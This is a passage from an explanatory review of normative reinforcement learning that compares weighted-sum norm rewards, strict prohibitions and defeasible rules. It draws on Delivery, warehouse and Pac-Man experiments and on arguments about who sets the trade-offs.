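Peschl and colleagues use a weighted sum for their learned norms and set its weights from a person's answers. This is sensible for a reward like f because a weighted sum tolerates small errors and a person can correct the scale.

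Limits and strict priorities better suit prohibitions inferred from behaviour, such as Scobee and Sastry's, because a program can count how often an agent breaks them. However, they also make mistaken prohibitions absolute. If the method wrongly forbids a harmless cell that no expert visited, the agent will avoid that cell even when a worker is trapped behind it. A weighted sum would let the agent cross the cell for a large enough reward, but it would also let the agent break the correct prohibitions.

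## When the task and the norm conflict

A weighted sum puts a price on every violation. How much this matters depends on what the norm is competing with, and there are three cases:

- The task and the norm compete for time. In the burning warehouse, every step the agent spends on a rescue is a step away from the extinguisher. Firefighting breaks no rule, so the only question is how much of each to do.
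- Breaking the norm speeds up the task. The agent reaches its goal sooner by walking through the bystander, or by stepping on a vase that stands in the way.
- Two norms demand different acts. For example, a robot may have to interrupt a conversation to warn someone of a danger.

Adding the task reward and the norm reward works best when the task and the norm compete for the agent's time, because more of one can often make up for less of the other. Adding them is harder to defend when the agent takes a shortcut through a bystander, who gains nothing from the time the agent saves.

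### The price of a violation

An agent trained on λ·r_P + (1 − λ)·f breaks the norm when λ times the extra task reward is larger than 1 − λ times the lost norm reward. In task points, the price of a violation is therefore

price = (lost norm reward) × (1 − λ) / λ

In the corridor, where the norm gap is 2.2, an agent with λ = 0.2 goes through the bystander once the short route gives more than about 8.8 in extra task reward, ignoring the entropy bonus. If AIRL had learned f at a tenth of the scale, the threshold would be about 0.88.

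| λ | Price with a norm gap of 2.2 | Price with a norm gap of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.8 | 1.98 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.055 |

A designer who tested only an agent trained on f alone, without an entropy bonus, would not notice the difference. The task reward needed to outweigh the norm also depends on how consistently the expert follows it. At λ = 0.2, it is about 18 for the expert who breaks the norm once in a hundred trips.

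The penalty for a collision doesn't rise with repetition, so if an agent passes ten bystanders and each shortcut is worth 9 points, it walks through all ten. Most people who would excuse one collision on an urgent errand would not excuse ten.

The same formula determines how far the warehouse agent will walk to rescue the last worker. An eight-step rescue loses 0.8 task points, so at λ = 0.2 the agent makes it only if it adds more than 0.2 to the norm return. A 16-step rescue has to add more than 0.4. In a large enough building, the agent would not rescue some workers because they would be too far away.

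### Packages, people, tiles and vases

Delivery, the second test world of Peschl and colleagues, contains all three conflicts. It is a 16 × 16 grid with 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases, all placed at random. The agent delivers, helps and cleans by interacting with a neighbouring cell, and breaks a vase by stepping on it. An episode lasts 50 steps, and the 36 interactions would leave only 14 for walking, so the agent cannot do everything.

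The task reward is +1 per delivery. The norms come from two expert programs, one that helps people and one that cleans tiles. Both avoid the vases, and neither delivers anything. MORAL learns a norm reward from each expert, then uses 25 comparisons to set the weights for the three rewards.

A program answered the comparisons according to a target ratio of deliveries to people helped to tiles cleaned. With a target of 3:1:1, it ranked a run with six deliveries, two people helped and two tiles cleaned above a run with three deliveries, one person helped and three tiles cleaned. Peschl and colleagues tested every target ratio with a 1, 2 or 3 for each goal. The trained agents mostly came very close to the target ratio.

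Matching the ratio is a lenient test because a run with three deliveries, one person helped and one clean tile fits 3:1:1 as well as a run with twice as much of each. The better evidence is that few agents did worse than another agent on every goal, so most were not wasting time.

The target ratios did not include vases, and agents with more weight on delivery broke more of them. Peschl and colleagues expected this, because the delivery reward does not penalize breaking them. To see how strong the effect can be, suppose both norm rewards subtract v points for a broken vase. With weights of 0.2 on delivery and 0.4 on each norm reward, breaking a vase increases the total reward if it lets the agent deliver more than 0.8v / 0.2 = 4v extra packages. With weights of 0.6 on delivery and 0.2 on each norm reward, this threshold is six times lower, at 0.4v / 0.6, or about 0.67v.

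For some ratios, the agent delivered a reasonable number of packages without breaking vases. But a user who wants many packages and no broken vases cannot adjust vase avoidance separately. Raising the weight on either norm reward protects the vases but also makes the agent spend more time helping or cleaning. A third expert who only avoided vases would give the user that control, but the designer would have to think of it in advance.

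Peschl and colleagues also trained the rival method that learns from preferences alone. The preferences they gave it favoured runs whose results were closer to MORAL's, which gives MORAL an advantage when the two methods are compared. With the ratios that put helping or cleaning first, the rival never learned to avoid vases. They suspect that runs with few broken vases seldom came up in the pairs of runs it learned from. An expert who always walks around vases shows how to avoid them in every demonstration.

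### Asking for broken vases

The researchers then tested what a hostile user could do. They trained agents on the two norm rewards and answered all 25 comparisons in favour of the run that broke more vases. In three training runs, the number of broken vases still fell during training.

This is because MORAL does not allow negative weights. If both rewards penalise broken vases, every sum of them with positive weights does too. A hostile user can still shift weight towards the more lenient expert's reward. If one reward subtracts 2 points per vase and the other 0.5, the user can bring the penalty close to 0.5 but cannot turn it into a bonus. Hostile answers also tend to contradict both rewards, which makes small weights more probable under MORAL's model of the user. Small weights make the agent more random by giving the entropy bonus more influence, but this effect was evidently too weak for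 the agent to keep breaking vases.

This test left out the task reward. If it were included, a hostile user could move nearly all the weight to delivery, and the penalty for breaking a vase would fall towards zero. The agent would then step on any vase on its shortest route, though it wouldn't look for others to break. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that the protection holds only if every reward in the sum leads to safe behaviour. The delivery reward does not, and the main experiment shows that a user who only wants more packages can cause the same damage.

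The protection also covers only harms that both experts visibly avoided and that AIRL learned correctly.

### Too much weight on the norm

If the norm has too much weight, the agent fails in the opposite way and neglects its task, like the car that never leaves the garage. The Pac-Man experiments of Neufeld and colleagues (2026) illustrate how the risk of this failure depends on the type of conflict.

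When the only norm was not to eat ghosts, a heavy penalty did little harm. As the penalty rose, agents ate fewer ghosts and scored fewer points until both figures levelled off, with the score at roughly the best possible without eating ghosts. The search for a good penalty returned 1,637 points per ghost, about eight times what a ghost is worth. When Neufeld and colleagues added the conflicting norm that Pac-Man must eat a ghost early in the game, the results no longer levelled off in this way. Too high a penalty for eating ghosts could make agents miss the deadline more often, and a high penalty for violating either norm reduced the score.

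A norm reward from AIRL has no such safe region, even when there is only one norm. This reward, f, gives a value to every step, so the more weight it has, the more the agent copies the expert's irrelevant habits at the expense of the task. A written penalty is zero for an agent that complies, so multiplying it by ten leaves that agent's rewards unchanged.

### Exceptions the expert never needed

Some norms should give way in an emergency. Suppose a person in Delivery collapses in a corner that two vases block off. Most people would break a vase to reach the person. With eight vases on 256 cells, this layout is rare, so the demonstrations may not include it.

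The agent will then choose whichever action has the highest total reward. If helping a person earns 3 points and breaking a vase loses 5, the agent won't break the vase to help. A smaller penalty would fix this case, but it would also let the agent break vases for other reasons. Suppose that reaching the person earns 10 points and making a batch of deliveries behind another vase earns 12. Any penalty small enough to allow the rescue also allows the deliveries, because the agent only compares the penalty with the points it would gain. To allow only the rescue, it needs an exception that depends on why it would break the vase.

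In principle, f could represent the exception, since it is a neural network that takes the whole grid as input. The penalty for a vase could disappear whenever someone is trapped behind it. But AIRL can learn this only if the experts demonstrate it, so somebody would have to anticipate the emergency and stage it.

When norms are written as rules, the designer can state the exception. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses defeasible rules, which hold unless something overrides them. A strong permission is a rule that explicitly allows an act in certain circumstances and so blocks the prohibition there. In the example of the trapped person, the designer would write that breaking vases is forbidden, but permitted when it is the only way to reach someone in danger.

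During training, a program turns the current situation into a list of facts. A theorem prover then checks whether the norms forbid the agent's action, and the agent receives a fixed penalty if they do. In the emergency the agent receives no penalty, however much weight the norm has, but it still receives the full penalty for the batch of deliveries. The norms can also include definitions, for example that stepping on a vase counts as breaking it.

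The agent also has to recognise when the exception applies. In one of their 2026 tests, Neufeld and colleagues forbade the agent from eating ghosts but permitted it to eat the blue one. The table gives averages per game.

| Agent | Blue ghosts eaten | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without norms | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1,498 |
| PPO with the norm and the permission | 0.73 | 0.02 | 963 |
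| Deep Q-network with the norm and the permission | 1.90 | 0.05 | 1,214 |

The PPO agent obeyed the prohibition but made little use of the permission. Neufeld and colleagues think it had trouble telling the ghosts apart using the features it received. Deep Q-networks that learned from images ate about twice as many forbidden ghosts as those that learned from features, because scared ghosts turn so pale that their colours are hard to distinguish. An agent that often fails to recognise an emergency will likewise obey the norm when it should not or break it without good reason.

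### Suspending a norm at a cost

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) defines a norm conflict as two obligations that the agent cannot fulfil together, so it has to break one of them. In standard logics of obligation, a single such conflict implies that everything is obligatory, so a program using such a logic could derive any duty.

Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot in a home. It has no task reward, because cleaning is itself one of its norms:

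| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

As with restraining bolts, the program tracks each norm with a state machine. If the robot can keep all its norms, the program computes the policy most likely to keep them. In a conflict, that probability is zero for every policy, so it can't be used to rank them. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend any norm for one time step. The norm's state machine stays in the same state for that step, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The best policy has the lowest expected total penalty, with later penalties discounted.

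Suppose someone is talking and is about to walk into a room with a harmful mess. To warn them, the robot must suspend the norm against interrupting for one step, which carries a penalty of 5. If it stays silent and the person gets hurt, the penalty is at least 40,000. The robot therefore interrupts, then follows the norm again one step later.

This is still a weighted sum, so it too involves trade-offs. The robot would interrupt someone for up to 39 steps to avoid one step of damage to itself. The trade-offs also depend on the discount factor γ. Leaving the rooms dirty forever carries a total penalty of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. One step of damage now carries a penalty of 200, so the robot would rather never clean again than suffer it at γ = 0.99, but would accept it at γ = 0.999. A designer might well choose γ for technical reasons without noticing this.

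The advantage over a learned norm reward is that people can inspect the weights directly, and a log can record which norm the robot suspended and when. The main weakness is that the penalty depends on how long a violation lasts, even though a one-second shove can be worse than an hour of loud music. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this dependence on duration is probably wrong for real moral norms.

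Neufeld's 2022 paper notes that the method handles only direct conflicts between weighted obligations and prohibitions, and cannot handle permissions or definitions. The paper instead describes a supervising program that filters out forbidden actions. When every action breaks some norm, the program scores each action by how much of the norm system it violates and recommends the one that violates the least.

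### Learning the weights from behaviour

The designers set the weights in the vacuum example. In a follow-up paper, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) learn the weights by watching someone whose norms conflict. They argue that inverse reinforcement learning hides such conflicts because it infers a single reward, which may be a compromise between several principles. Their method takes the written norms as given and looks for the weights under which the best norm-following behaviour is closest to the demonstrations, measured by KL divergence.

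The test world is a 3 × 3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left cell and wants to spend as much time as possible in the top left one, but the cell between them is bad. Moves succeed 80 per cent of the time. The direct path takes two moves and includes one step in the bad cell, while the way around takes four. Call the weights w_good and w_bad. Ignoring failed moves and discounting, the direct path is better if

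w_bad < 2 × w_good

The weights add up to one, so a demonstrator who takes the direct path reveals only that w_bad is below two thirds. It could be 0.1 or 0.6. As in the corridor, changing the length of the detour would narrow the range. The method also treats every action the demonstrator took in a given state as permissible there, even a careless one taken only once.

Combining this with learning from demonstrations seems promising for Delivery. Written norms would cover the vases, and the expert's behaviour would determine how much weight those norms get. But someone must first write the norms, which the designer of a norm reward was trying to avoid.

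### Deadlines and making amends

Some conflicts arise only because of timing. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish maintenance obligations, which the agent must meet at every step until a deadline, from achievement obligations, which it must meet once before a deadline. The Pac-Man norm of eating a ghost before scoring 100 points is an achievement obligation. The agent violates it if the score reaches 100 before Pac-Man has eaten a ghost.

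When this norm and the ban on eating ghosts both applied, PPO agents usually ate exactly one ghost by the deadline, but in 5.6 per cent of games they ate more than one, and in 1.6 per cent they ate a ghost and still missed the deadline. In those games they broke the ban at least once without helping to satisfy the other norm. Agents that learned from images could not handle the conflict at all. Neufeld and colleagues blame the delay, since the penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only at the deadline, while the penalty for eating one is immediate.

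They also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after the agent has broken another norm. Pac-Man had to give up a turn whenever it ate a ghost. PPO agents almost always did so, and still won 90 per cent of their games. Apologies and compensation are everyday examples of such obligations. Unless someone adds a similar rule to a weighted sum, an agent that has taken the penalty for breaking a vase has no incentive to clear up the pieces.

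### Whether a demonstrated policy is ethical

Researchers often describe agents like these as ethical or value-aligned. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) question this with ideas from metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, legal and other standards have in common. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call an act moral is to judge it by a moral standard, which is distinct from the standard of self-interest.
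2. In reinforcement learning, the task reward plays the part of self-interest, and a policy is rational if it maximises that reward.
3. By analogy, a policy is moral if it maximises a separate moral reward.
4. Noothigattu and colleagues' norm policy for Pac-Man maximises a reward that mixes game points with a penalty for eating ghosts, so it has no separate moral reward.
5. There is therefore "no principled basis" for calling that policy moral.

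Knoks and Slavkovik also want an agent's behaviour to be explainable in terms of reasons. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child still had a reason to keep the promise, which is why they should apologise. A single reward adds all the reasons together, so the outweighed one disappears. Scheutz and Little (2025) make the related complaint that agents trained by reinforcement learning, including those that use inverse reinforcement learning, never form normative principles, so they cannot cite one to justify breaking another.

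Knoks and Slavkovik also object to fixed priorities. They credit Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues with giving each value its own reward, which allows for different kinds of reasons. But the values are ranked the same way in every situation, whereas a promise might outweigh someone's welfare in some circumstances and not in others. A milder version of this objection applies to the fixed weight in a sum. That weight lets a serious promise outweigh a trivial benefit, but the relative importance of promises and benefits never changes.

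The best reply is to claim only that the agent follows a norm its designers stipulated, which anyone can check. "The agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game" is a testable result, whether or not it is right to call the agent ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that stipulated norms provide clear criteria, and they do not regard their own test as decisive.

Their test also concerns how an agent's rewards are structured more than what those rewards favour. They discuss an early proposal by David Abel and colleagues in which an agent is unsure whether it ought to bake a cake for three people or kill them. One of the two possible moral rewards gives 3 points for killing. They find this moral theory very odd but still count the separate moral reward as a strength. A separate reward therefore gives the word "moral" a definite meaning, but it does not make the agent behave any better.

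The reward was mixed because the chosen demonstrator was a program that also played for points. Peschl's warehouse expert cared only about rescues, so the norm reward learned from it gives nothing for firefighting. That reward is closer to what Knoks and Slavkovik ask for, although it also reflects the expert's habits.

The reply is weaker when nobody can state the norm. The designers then cannot stipulate it or count violations, so they can say only that the agent behaves like a particular expert, and whether that is good depends on the expert.

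### Who sets the trade-off

In MORAL, the designer chooses the task reward and the experts, and then one person answers the comparisons. Peschl and colleagues present this as a way to keep humans in charge of the trade-offs. The person who answers the comparisons has a lot of power over people who are not consulted, such as the workers in the warehouse.

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2024), a review of the field's ethical side, give an example where one person's choice seems entirely proper. A passenger in a self-driving car has a bad back, little money and no hurry. The passenger gives speed a weight of 0.1, cost 0.5 and comfort 0.4. At a speed bump, the car compares two actions:

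| Action | Speed | Cost saving | Comfort | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Accelerate | 5 | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |

The car brakes, but it would accelerate if the gain in speed were worth more than 15 instead of 5. The passenger is entitled to set that value because the risk is to their own back. If a pedestrian were crossing at the speed bump, the passenger would be deciding how much someone else's safety counts against speed.

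Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't fully solve this. In another example from Deschamps and colleagues, a delivery truck serves two clients, and its owner needs to keep both. A sum with equal weights gives the same score to ten deliveries to one client as to five deliveries to each. Choosing a client at random each day is fair on average, but one client still gets nothing that day. The owner can instead score each day by the number of deliveries to the client who received fewer, and the truck then has to keep track of whom it has served. Two groups with conflicting norms could reasonably ask for the same kind of scoring.

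The hostile-preference test suggests that the experts could jointly set a minimum standard that no user can undo, while the user decides only where the experts disagree. To keep this arrangement when there is a task reward, the designer could cap the task's weight. In Delivery, if the weight on packages is never more than c times the combined weight on the two norm rewards, the agent will not break a vase to deliver fewer than v / c extra packages. But v is in the arbitrary units of f, so the designer would have to measure it again after every run of AIRL. Someone would also have to decide how many packages a vase is worth, and the owner of the vases may disagree with the courier company.
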